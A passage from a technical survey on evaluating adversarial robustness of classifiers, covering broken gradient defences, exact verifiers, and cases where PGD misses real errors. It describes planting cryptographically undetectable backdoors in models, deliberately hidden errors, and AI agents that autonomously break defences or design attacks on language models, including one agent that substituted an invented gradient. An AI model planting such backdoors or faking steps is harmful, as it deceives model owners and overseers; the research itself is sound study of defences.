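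Carlini demonstrated an even simpler repair in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A defence published at a leading computer security conference classified 92% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. When its designers attacked it, accuracy rose to 100% on the subset tested. Carlini changed one character of the code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

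The defence was almost certainly SABRE, which filters an image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, describes how its designers released four versions of the code, and how a change to one line of code or one setting broke each of them:

- The original version applied BPDA to a filter that was already differentiable, which replaced a good gradient with a poor one. Without BPDA, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0%.
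- The next version added a rounding function that was supposed to have a usable slope. Between its jumps, the function equalled the rounded value minus a small multiple of the input. It therefore rose overall but sloped slightly downward almost everywhere, and an attack that followed the slope moved away from the adversarial examples. This time the repair was to add BPDA, and accuracy fell to 0% on a CIFAR-10 network that Carlini had trained.
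- Another version rounded the image to eight levels with no attempt at smoothing. The gradient was zero and accuracy seemed to be 90%. An attack that left out the rounding while it searched reduced accuracy to 0%.
- The last version removed the rounding. PGD raised its accuracy to 100%, and a minus sign in front of the step size brought it down to 4%. Carlini did not establish why the gradient pointed the wrong way.

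BPDA caused the attack to fail in one version and fixed it in the next, so an evaluator can't choose a repair from the type of defence alone. The evaluator also has to check that the attack's steps lower the margin.

The original SABRE paper also reported about 93% accuracy with a budget of 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey, and no classifier can recover what the image used to show. The designers replied that this argument was sound in theory but did not guarantee that an attack would find such an image. That is true, but it means the high accuracy came from a failed search. They also said they had left attacks built specifically against SABRE for future work.

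### AI agents that repair attacks

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this kind of repair without help. It collected 51 defences as researchers had published them and 24 more that a self-study course had rewritten as clean exercises. A defence counted as broken if the agent's attack reduced accuracy to less than half its original level.

The agent had to run each defence, make it differentiable, check that a single gradient step was useful, and then build an attack with many steps. With the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 published defences running, made 22 differentiable, found a useful single step for 13, and broke 11.

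Most of the attacks therefore failed before there was a search that could get stuck. Twenty defences stopped the agent at the programming stage, often because they altered the image in complicated ways. Another nine had a step that the agent couldn't make differentiable. In one case the agent replaced such a step with an invented gradient that was just the sum of the pixels. Only two defences passed the single-step check and then withstood the longer attack. Carlini and colleagues attribute failures at that last stage to obfuscated gradients, for which the agent never found the right fix. These counts are rough, since deciding whether a gradient is "useful" takes some judgement.

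*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports in its final version that a combination of agents broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. Those models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the scores are better read as a minimum for what agents can now do. Agents have also gone from repairing attacks to inventing them. In *Claudini*, coding agents designed algorithms for attacking language models, and these algorithms outperformed the existing ones.

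### What a clean set of indicators leaves open

If none of the six indicators fires, a better attack may still succeed. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't prove that a program has none. For example, after they repaired the attack on defensive distillation, no indicator fired, but one of the 100 images was still classified correctly. A different attack, which adjusts its step size and also works with the logits, got that image misclassified as well.

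A search can also miss a large share of the errors without triggering any of the indicators. Suppose an attacker can change one feature by an amount δ between −1 and 1, and the margin peaks at 0.4 when δ = −0.1. The margin falls by 0.2 per unit to the right of the peak and by 0.8 per unit to the left, where it drops below zero at δ = −0.6. An attack that starts at δ = 0 goes right and stops at the edge of the permitted interval, where the margin is still 0.18. The gradient exists, the surface is smooth and the search has settled. Without the limit, the attack would reach an error at δ = 1.9, so the sixth indicator isn't triggered either. Yet a fifth of the permitted interval, from −1 to −0.6, consists of adversarial examples. A restart from the left of the peak would find them, but the attacker has no sign that one is needed.

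Researchers still rely on such checks to defend new methods. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) follows the guidelines of Athalye and colleagues to argue that its defence doesn't obfuscate gradients. For example, the defence keeps a steady advantage over its baseline as the attack gets stronger. A defence that failed this check would be suspect, but Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of signs might not cover every case.

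New faults also keep appearing. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on testing classifiers, reports that evaluators had been incorrectly computing the gradient through defences that clean an image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that removes noise in many small steps. The review finds no single procedure that handles all the kinds of system now in use. A similar problem has appeared with privacy defences, which try to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) argues that some of these defences make the data harder for one search to find without removing the underlying weakness.

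*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the evaluator's task for a classifier to the condition that the gradient is smooth and following it leads to adversarial examples. A successful attack meets this condition. If the attack fails, though, the evaluator can't use the condition to tell whether the search was broken, because a classifier with no errors within the budget has no adversarial examples to find.

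## The view that some obstacles are real

A gradient attack can miss an error even if its code is correct and its gradient is accurate. Complexity theory and cryptography both provide examples of networks that defeat more than a careless attacker, and some researchers have tried to train classifiers that are expensive to search. To judge these results, it helps to separate three claims about a classifier:

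- **No error exists.** The classifier gives the right answer for every input within the budget.
- **No efficient search finds an error.** Errors may exist, but finding one would take more computation than any realistic attacker has.
- **This attack found no error.** One particular search failed, with its own objective, starting points and number of steps.

For any attack that a realistic attacker could run, each claim implies the one below it, but not the one above. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) calls robustness "information-theoretic" when no error exists and "computational" when no efficient attacker can find one. A failed attack directly supports only the last claim in the list.

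### Why no fast search always succeeds

In complexity theory, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which an efficient algorithm can check the evidence for a "yes". Whether a network makes an error in a given region is in NP, because a proposed error can be checked by running the network on it. NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class. Most researchers believe that no efficient algorithm answers them in every case, though nobody has proved it.

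Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that checking a ReLU network for errors is NP-complete. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle consists of variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU is enough to work out a clause:

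1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

Here q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of the clause's three terms. The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise, so the results for n clauses add up to n only if the inputs solve the puzzle. An algorithm that could always determine whether the network's output can reach n would therefore also solve 3-SAT.

The proof is more complicated when a network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original argument and showed that the result holds for networks with a single hidden layer. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proved the same result for the attacker's question of whether any input within ε of the original gets a different answer. If no efficient algorithm can solve NP-complete problems, as most researchers believe,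 then every efficient attack misses errors on some networks, including PGD with any practical number of steps and restarts.

### A network full of traps

A small network shows what such a failure can look like. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, encodes 3-SAT puzzles in networks whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. When every input is 0 or 1, the output is a third of the number of true clauses. One test puzzle has three variables and eight clauses. Setting all three variables to 0 makes every clause true, so the output is 8/3, or about 2.67. At the other seven corners of the input cube, the output is at most 2.33.

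If an output above 2.5 counts as an error, all the errors lie near one corner. Soltanalian's formula for the output implies that the slope never pushes an input across 0.5, so a gradient attack ends at the corner nearest its starting point. It finds no error at the other seven corners and cannot leave them, so a random start succeeds one time in eight.

Ten copies of this network, each with its own three inputs, make the search much harder. If the ten outputs are added and only a total above 26.5 counts as an error, the attack has to reach the right corner in all ten copies at once. A random start succeeds about once in a billion tries, so an attack with 100,000 restarts has about one chance in 10,000 of succeeding.

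These traps are a real feature of the network, and repairing the gradient would not remove them. But an attacker who notices that the copies are independent can easily find the errors by searching each copy separately, which takes about 80 starts in total. The gradient attack's failure therefore doesn't show that every efficient search would fail. The clauses in a hard 3-SAT puzzle share variables, so an attacker can't split the problem this way.

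### Why the worst case says little about typical networks

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks that anyone could build. Marro and Lombardi point out that they chose the networks in their proofs without considering how likely such networks are to arise in practice. Following the gradient usually finds an error on the random networks studied by Daniely and Schacham and by Bubeck and colleagues, though these networks are also artificial.

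Exact solvers also do better than the worst case suggests. Once each ReLU is fixed as either active or zero, the network is linear and searching for an error is easy. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues nevertheless analysed networks of this size from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. For five inputs to one network, they tested whether a change within each of five budgets could alter the network's advice. Their solver settled all 25 questions, and the slowest took about four hours. It could rule out most combinations without examining them. On small image classifiers, Marro and Lombardi compared exact solutions with the best result from seven ordinary attacks, which overestimated the distance to the nearest error by only 2% to 5% on average.

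*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the problem remains NP-complete even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons per layer. Such a network can be very deep, and each layer can fold the interval again, so the output may rise and fall an enormous number of times. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) finds that, as the number of inputs grows, brute-force enumeration is essentially the best that any exact method can do in general, and concludes that practical methods need heuristics.

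Hard cases can also persist when the weights change slightly. Soltanalian added random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, and proved that no exact solver can be fast on average for every network that this produces. The proof assumes a slightly stronger version of the usual belief about NP-complete problems. Soltanalian says the theorem doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard.

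Defenders also face a hard problem in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi proved that choosing weights to make a ReLU network robust around even one input belongs to a class of problems that researchers think are even harder than NP-complete ones. They suggest that this helps explain why attackers have beaten so many defences.

### Errors that cryptography can hide

NP-completeness means each efficient attack fails on some network, but it doesn't identify a network on which all of them fail. Cryptography can, because it relies on problems that are hard in nearly every instance, not just in the worst case.

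In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, without the key, no efficient algorithm can find a single input on which this classifier differs from an honest one, even with full knowledge of its weights. If the honest classifier has no adversarial examples, the dishonest one still has them near every input, but no efficient attacker can find any without the key.

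The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography, including digital signatures, depends on the same assumption. A signature is a string of characters that proves who approved a message. Anyone can check it with a public key, but only the holder of a secret key can produce it.

The signature check gives a yes-or-no answer, which doesn't show a forger how close an attempt came. Suppose a lock has a code of 20 characters, each with 64 possible values. If the lock showed how many characters were right, a thief could work them out one at a time in at most 1,280 tries. If it shows only success or failure, there are about 10³⁶ codes to try. Such a check is a plateau for a gradient attack, because a signature with one wrong character gets the same rejection as a random string. Parity, which flips whenever any single bit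 flips, causes a similar problem for training.

The repairs that worked on obfuscated gradients don't help here. An attacker could replace the signature check with a smooth function, as BPDA does for a rounding step, but following its slope wouldn't lead to valid signatures. If it did, it would be an efficient way to forge them, which the cryptographic assumption rules out. Random restarts fail too, because valid signatures make up a negligible share of all possible strings.

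This is the clearest case in which errors exist but no efficient search finds them. That holds only for attackers without the company's key, which makes the errors easy to find. Somebody also planted these errors. Researchers can plant errors without cryptography, to test whether an attack finds them, but neither kind of planting is evidence that ordinary training hides errors this well.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for one simple family of networks, that an inspector with the weights and the training data can't efficiently tell whether a network contains hidden errors. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. The result makes it harder to certify robustness by inspecting a finished network, because a robust network and one with an error next to every input can be impossible to tell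 apart efficiently.

A customer can reduce the risk without finding the errors. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a method that averages the model's output over random changes to the input. If these changes are much larger than the ones that trigger the errors, the average is almost the same with and without the trigger. But the customer needs to know roughly how large the triggering changes are, and more averaging makes the model less accurate.

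Garg and colleagues had earlier used signatures to protect a classifier. In their artificial task, genuine inputs arrive signed, and an attacker who alters one can't produce a new signature for it. They also designed a task with two answers in which efficient attackers almost never succeed, while an attacker with unlimited computing power fools the classifier about half the time. Ordinary photographs don't arrive signed, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether this kind of protection could benefit practical tasks such as image classification.

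### Training a classifier to disrupt the search

A defender without a proof of robustness can still try to make the attacker's search take more computation. Some defenders have built traps for attacks that search over text. Others train classifiers whose gradients guide the search poorly, as Zou and colleagues recently did using reinforcement learning.

During training, about half of this network's outputs were completely random and the rest followed its own probabilities, with a reward for each correct answer. Training took about 300 minutes on one processor, compared with 20 minutes for an ordinary network of the same design. The reinforcement-trained network classified 88.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the ordinary one 90.7%.

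The rise in accuracy under PGD from 5% to 56% occurred at a very large budget, an ℓ₂ distance of 7.0, which is enough to change every value in the image by about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a distance of 0.25, both networks were about 75% accurate. The gap grew quickly at larger distances, and at 2.0 one network was 69% accurate and the other 18%.

Zou and colleagues attribute the gap to the gradients that PGD followed. On unaltered images, the average gradient length was similar for the two networks, at 1.95 for the reinforcement-trained one and 2.16 for the ordinary one. During the attack, the reinforcement-trained network's gradients became much shorter, and successive gradients often pointed in conflicting directions.

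Conflicting directions slow an attack because its steps partly cancel. If T steps of length s all point the same way, the attack travels a distance of Ts, but if their directions are unrelated, it typically travels only about s√T. PGD took steps of length 0.3 here, so it would need 24 aligned steps to cover a distance of 7.0, or about 540 unrelated ones. It had 250. Zou and colleagues connect this distance to the margin with a simple bound:

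margin after the attack ≥ margin before − L · R

where R is the distance the attack has moved and L is the most that the margin can change per unit of distance. An attack that barely moves therefore can't lower the margin by much. But the bound applies only to the path that PGD took, and another attack may take a better one.

### The errors that remained

The other attacks that Zou and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10 gave very different results. The table shows the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly.

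| Attack | Ordinary | Reinforcement | Ordinary, with adversarial training | Reinforcement, with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ₂ budget of 7.0 | 5 | 56 | 5 | 49 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 13 | 16 | 25 | 38 |
| APGD, which adjusts its own step size | 15 | 17 | 25 | 36 |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 12 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| Adversarial examples made on the ordinary network | 6 | 8 | 10 | 31 |

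Without adversarial training, reinforcement learning gave a large advantage only against PGD with an ℓ₂ budget. With an ℓ∞ budget, PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so small gradients no longer hinder it. Square Attack, which changes randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps the changes that help, did equally well against both networks.

Adversarial examples made on the ordinary network are the most direct evidence that the errors remained. They stayed within the same ℓ₂ budget as the PGD attack in the first row, so PGD missed existing errors on at least 47% of the test images. An attacker could find those errors by training an ordinary network for 20 minutes and attacking that instead. The claim "This attack found no error" was true for these images, but the two stronger claims were false.

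The PGD results alone showed one of Athalye and colleagues' signs of a bad gradient, because the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy fell by only two percentage points when the budget rose from 0.5 to 2.0. PGD also struggled against a deeper network with no defence. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 kept 68% accuracy at a budget of 7.0 when it had been pretrained on other data. Zou and colleagues suggest that deeper networks of this type learn smoother representations. But PGD's poor search explains at least part of the high accuracy, because adversarial examples made on another network reduced it to 58%.

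The results with adversarial training are harder to dismiss. Both kinds of network also learned from images altered by a single gradient step. The reinforcement-trained version then did better than the ordinary one in every row of the table, including the two attacks that don't use its gradients. Misleading gradients can't explain that advantage, so this network may really have fewer errors within the budget. But the advantage was much smaller on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, where the ordinary version did slightly better under APGD (19% against 18%). Zou and colleagues left attacks designed specifically for reinforcement-trained networks to future work, and such attacks might find more errors.

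## How often gradient search misses an adversarial input that exists

Zou and colleagues knew that PGD had missed errors only because another attack found them. Comparing attacks can't reveal errors that all of them miss. Counting those errors requires an exact verifier, a program that either finds an error within the perturbation budget or proves that none exists.

### How an exact verifier works

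*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) rewrites the search for an adversarial input as a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The layers between the ReLUs are already linear, so the difficulty is in expressing the ReLUs as linear constraints.

Suppose that the input v to one ReLU stays between −2 and 3 for every permitted image, and call its output r. The verifier adds a yes-or-no variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

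r ≥ 0
r ≥ v
r ≤ 3a
r ≤ v + 2(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force r to be 0, and the second then requires v to be 0 or negative. If a = 1, the second and fourth force r to equal v, and the first then requires v to be 0 or positive. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. For any other unit, that unit's lower and upper limits on v replace −2 and 3.

The verifier writes such constraints for the whole network, limits each pixel's change to ε, and requires a negative margin. Any solution contains the pixel values of an adversarial example. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the classifier is right everywhere in the region.

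The search can still be huge in the worst case, but in practice many of the yes-or-no variables are unnecessary. For example, if a ReLU receives 3p − 2q + 1, where p is between 0.4 and 0.6 and q between 0.1 and 0.3, its input is always between 1.6 and 2.6. The ReLU never switches off, so the verifier can treat it as linear.

For the remaining units, the solver can start with an easier problem in which the variable a may be a fraction. In the example above, with v = 0 and a = 0.4, the constraints allow r to be as high as 1.2, although the true output is 0. The easier problem therefore allows everything the network can do and some things it can't. If it contains no error, neither does the network. If it seems to contain one, the verifier runs the network on the suspect input. If that is a false alarm, the verifier picks a ReLU and splits the problem into two, one with the ReLU on and one with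 it off.

This procedure is called branch and bound, and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) showed that it includes earlier verification methods as special cases. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it on a network with two inputs, where an error means that a certain quantity is zero or negative. The verifier's first estimate of the quantity's lowest possible value is −2.7, but the input it flags is a false alarm. Splitting one ReLU gives two smaller problems with estimates of −2.52 and −2.65, and the inputs flagged in both are also false alarms. The next split produces four smaller problems. Two have positive estimates, so they contain no error. The third needs further splitting, and the fourth yields a real error.

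### Counting the errors that PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues were the first to determine the exact error rate of an MNIST classifier under attack at ε = 0.1, which was 4.38%. Of the 10,000 test images, the network misclassified 189 without any attack. Another 249 had an adversarial example within ε, and PGD failed to find one for 27 of them.

The table gives their results for this network and others. An image is attackable if the network classifies it correctly but can be made to misclassify it by altering it. The last column gives the share of attackable images on which PGD failed. Shares are marked "at least" where the solver ran out of time on some images, because PGD may have missed adversarial inputs for those images too. Certified training minimizes a provable upper limit on the loss.

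| Network | ε | Wrong without attack | Wrong under PGD | Errors found by solver | Attackable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Same design, trained for larger ε | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Same design, trained for larger ε | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Same design, trained for larger ε | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
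| MNIST, larger convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12% | At least 34% |
| MNIST, fully connected, adversarial training | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial training | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21% | At least 3% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified training | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84% | At least 15% |

PGD found most of the errors in every row where the solver settled all the images, and the solver found an error wherever PGD did. At ε = 0.1, the errors PGD missed barely affect the first network's measured robust accuracy, which is 95.9% under PGD against a true value of 95.6%. At ε = 0.4, PGD gives 60.8% and the true value is 51.0%, a gap large enough to change a comparison between two defences.

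The misses were concentrated on images whose nearest error was almost ε away. Tjeng and colleagues reason that PGD succeeds only if it starts in the basin of some adversarial example, and that these basins probably cover less of the region when the nearest error is far from the original image. Suppose an attacker can change two features, u and v, by up to 1 each. If the classifier is wrong wherever u + v exceeds 1, the nearest error is 0.5 away and errors fill 12.5% of the region. If it is wrong only where u + v exceeds 1.9, the nearest error is 0.95 away and errors fill 0.125% of the region. PGD would still reach those errors from any starting point if the loss rose smoothly toward them, but when the loss is uneven, PGD is more likely to miss a smaller region of errors.

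Distance was not the whole explanation. At the same distance to the nearest error, PGD did worse on networks trained for a larger ε.

This analysis of distance used a single random start for each image, so more starts might have found some of the adversarial inputs it missed. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran PGD for 200 steps with 10 random restarts and compared it with Tjeng and colleagues' solver. On one large MNIST network whose certified training used the kind of interval calculation shown above for a single ReLU, PGD missed at most 21% of attackable images at ε = 0.2, 30% at 0.3 and 34% at 0.4. These are maximums because Gowal and colleagues counted an image as attackable if the solver ran out of time on it.

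They also tested a network trained by the older certified method, which was used for the convolutional networks with certified training in the table. At ε = 0.3, PGD missed at most 6% of this network's attackable images, compared with 21% and at least 34% for the two in the table. The networks were not identical, but the difference suggests that extra restarts can find many of the missed errors. The results for the large network leave open the possibility that extra restarts still miss a substantial share.

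### An "eight" that could become a "two"

Gowal and colleagues examined in detail one miss on a handwritten "eight", using a network with certified training at ε = 0.1. After 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts, the network still classified the worst image found as an "eight". The solver found another image within the same perturbation budget that the network classified as a "two".

A plot of the loss on a two-dimensional slice through the permitted region shows why PGD failed. One direction led from the original image to PGD's best result and the other to the solver's adversarial example. The misclassified images occupied only a corner of this slice. Over much of the rest, the gradient was accurate but pointed toward PGD's result instead of that corner.

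Gowal and colleagues give step size as a second reason. If the steps stay too large, the projection can make the attack bounce between the region's edges without ever landing in the corner. Smaller steps near the end would fix this but wouldn't change where the gradient pointed earlier in the search.

The plot shows only two directions in a 784-dimensional input space, and Gowal and colleagues needed the solver's answer to choose one of them. There could still be a downhill path to the "two" that leaves this slice. But the plot shows that a standard attack with restarts can miss an error on a small network, even when nobody has deliberately obscured its gradients.

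### Errors planted to stay hidden

Tjeng and colleagues noted that their results on distance suggest a vulnerable network could be made to look robust by training it so that its errors lie almost ε away. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks much like this to test verifiers, since a verifier that reports "no error" on a network with a known error must contain a bug.

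The researchers trained 26 small networks on random data. Each input was a list of 10, 25 or 75 numbers with one of two labels chosen at random. For each network, they picked ten inputs and planted one misclassified input near each, changing every number by 98% to 100% of ε. They planted nothing near another ten inputs, so that a verifier's developers could not assume the answer was always the same.

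Training then had two goals that pulled against each other. One part of the loss pushed the network to give the wrong answer at the planted points. The other was adversarial training, which pushed it to give the right answer everywhere that PGD looked. Two changes to the usual method made this work:

- **A small margin.** The first part of the loss stopped pushing once the wrong class led by 0.01. A larger lead would have made the error easier to find. If the margin can change by at most L per unit of distance, a point where it is −D must have errors all around it out to a distance of at least D/L, so a deep error can't be a tiny one.
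- **A memory of past attacks.** Adversarial training normally uses only the latest attack on each input, and fixing the network there can break it somewhere else. Zhou and colleagues kept the changes found in the last 300 rounds of training and used all of them.

In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the average distance from a planted error to the nearest correctly classified point was 0.00026 with ε = 0.5, and 0.00073 with ε = 0.2. On average, a shift of less than half a per cent of the permitted change therefore restored the right answer.

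Zhou and colleagues then tried to find the planted errors using PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, or five million steps per input, followed by AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted errors. They missed at least seven of the ten errors in each of 22 networks, but found all ten in one network.

These results prove that a network can have many errors that gradient search misses even when it uses a lot of computation. They are weak evidence of how common such errors are, because hiding them took deliberate effort. In tests on one network design, training with the small margin left an average of 5.8 to 10 out of ten errors hidden, depending on the setting, while training with the standard cross-entropy loss instead left 0 to 1.2. Without the memory of past attacks, no planted error stayed hidden. Ordinary adversarial training did not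 hide errors this well even when someone was trying to plant them.

The benchmark also exposed bugs in three established verifiers. Two, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, wrongly certified inputs with hidden errors in networks that average neighbouring values. Both used a software library written as if the averaging windows never overlapped or left gaps, and the library's developers have since fixed the bug. The third, the 2023 version of Marabou, certified 90% of the inputs with hidden errors in one small transformer and 100% in another. Its developers suspect a problem with how it interacts with an outside solver.

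When a verifier finds an adversarial input, anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input, so the misses that Tjeng and colleagues counted don't depend on trusting a proof. But a bug of this kind could make the verifier wrongly report that no adversarial input exists, which would make PGD look more thorough than it was.

### Searching activation patterns instead of pixels

Branch and bound can also serve as an attack. For a given pattern of active ReLUs, a linear solver can find the lowest margin without getting stuck in a local minimum. The attacker then searches for a better pattern instead of a better direction to move the pixels. Higher margins between two local minima don't block this search, because it can go from one pattern to another without passing through the images in between.

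Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, built a branch-and-bound attack. Attacks that take little compute first supply a pool of promising images, whose activation patterns then guide the search. The team concentrated on hard cases, which Zhang defined in a talk as images that no verifier could certify and that survived both AutoAttack and 500 restarts of PGD with 1,000 steps each. The new attack found adversarial examples for some of these images, and it was faster and more successful than a general-purpose solver. The test shows that PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist, but it does not measure how often this happens, because it included only images on which PGD had already failed.

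An earlier attack that doesn't use gradient descent gave similar evidence on larger networks. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), Croce, Rauber and Hein found that robust accuracy measured with this attack was similar to that measured with PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack in some cases and significantly lower in others.

Verifiers can also check how close an attack came to the nearest error. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) reports a test of 40 images on each of three MNIST networks, or 120 cases. AutoAttack first searched for the smallest change to each image that caused an error. A verifier then searched for a smaller one, lowering the limit on the change's size by 2% at a time until it proved that no error remained or ran out of time after 30 minutes. The verifier found a smaller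 change than AutoAttack in 53% of the cases, by an average of 26% and at most 58%.

Those gaps are much larger than the 2% to 5% that Marro and Lombardi measured when they took the best of seven attacks. The two studies used different networks and attacks, so neither set of results is a reliable estimate for classifiers in general. The verifier in the 2022 test searched only for errors in the class that AutoAttack had reached, so it may have missed closer errors in other classes.

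### Which networks an exact check can reach

The time an exact check takes depends less on the size of a network than on how many of its ReLUs can switch on or off within the permitted region. Tjeng and colleagues tested one certified network with 48,064 ReLUs, of which only about 312 could switch for a typical image at ε = 0.1. They also compared two networks with the same design and 4,804 ReLUs each. The solver took an average of 3.5 seconds per image on the one with certified training, where about 121 ReLUs could switch, and 136 seconds on the one with adversarial training, where about 546 could.

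As a result, exact checks are least informative for adversarially trained networks, where a failed attack is hardest to interpret. For the slower of those two networks, the solver found errors on 4.21% of images but could prove only that the true figure was no higher than 7.21%. PGD may therefore have missed anywhere from 3% to half of the attackable images. Gowal and colleagues could not obtain any useful limit for their adversarially trained networks in the time they allowed.

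The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues checked had 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver reached an answer for all but 0.31% of its CIFAR-10 test images. But that network misclassified 73% of the images without any attack. The training that made it easy to check also made it a poor classifier, and its loss surface may not resemble that of a more accurate one.

Verifiers have improved since then. An annual competition tests them on shared problems, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports entries from eight teams on 25 benchmarks. Fukuda and colleagues made branch and bound faster by first examining the subproblems most likely to contain an error. Across 552 problems, their method was up to 15 times faster on MNIST and up to 25 times faster on CIFAR-10.

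Exact methods are also becoming practical for attacks that change only a few pixels but may change them by any amount. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels from an MNIST image. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) rules out large groups of these choices at once and sends only the hardest sets of five pixels to an exact solver. On small image classifiers, it proved that no five-pixel change could cause an error for 87% of the candidate cases with fully connected networks and 86% with convolutional ones. The best earlier verifier proved this for 43% and 61%.

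## How an attack can get out of a poor region

Exact solvers are too slow for most large networks, so researchers still rely on gradient attacks and have spent years making them harder to stop. Each improvement suits a particular obstacle:

| Obstacle | What can get the search moving |
|---|---|
| A trap near the starting point | Restarts from other points |
| A crease or rugged surface that makes the steps conflict | Momentum and shorter steps |
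| Steps too short to leave a basin, or too long to settle in one | A step size that starts large and shrinks |
| A plateau caused by saturated probabilities | An objective based on logits |
| A slope that leads toward the wrong rival class | Separate attacks on several classes |
| A gradient that is missing or misleading | A repair such as BPDA or EoT, or a search without gradients |

The wrong remedy may achieve little. The ResNet-20 in *Busting the Paper Ballot* withstood plain PGD, the unlimited PGD with momentum mentioned earlier, and an attack that adjusts its own step size, all of which used cross-entropy. The paper attributes this to gradient masking, which momentum and step-size adjustment don't remove.

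### Restarts

The chance that n random starts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of starting points that lead to an error. In the opening one-dimensional example, p is about 0.58, so one start fails about 42% of the time and five starts all fail about 1.3% of the time. For small p, an attacker needs about 3/p starts to have a 95% chance of success. If p is one in a million, the attacker needs about three million starts for a single image.

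Real images differ widely in p, the chance that a single start succeeds. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce et al., 2019) tested an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes against attacks with an ℓ₂ budget of 2.0. PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 79.6% with one start, 67.4% with ten and 59.8% with 100. A single run of the paper's own attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 16.7%, so most of the images that survived PGD did have errors within the budget. If p had been the same for every vulnerable image, ten starts of PGD would have reduced accuracy to about 23%. Some images must therefore have had a fairly large p, and many others a p so small that 100 starts were not enough.

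Restarts can still work if the attacker runs enough of them. Two other MNIST defences, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, kept 62.4% and 70.6% accuracy against one run of PGD. With 10,000 restarts, PGD reduced those accuracies to 4.1% and 5.0%.

Longer runs are a poor substitute for restarts. In Durgule's attacks on clothing classifiers, the loss levelled off within 20 steps. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes, and the loss tended to level off below the best value another attack reached.

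### Momentum and the step size

Momentum adds part of the previous move to the current one. In Croce and Hein's version, one step on the margin is

zₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − η · sign ∇m(xₖ) )
xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75 (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25 (xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

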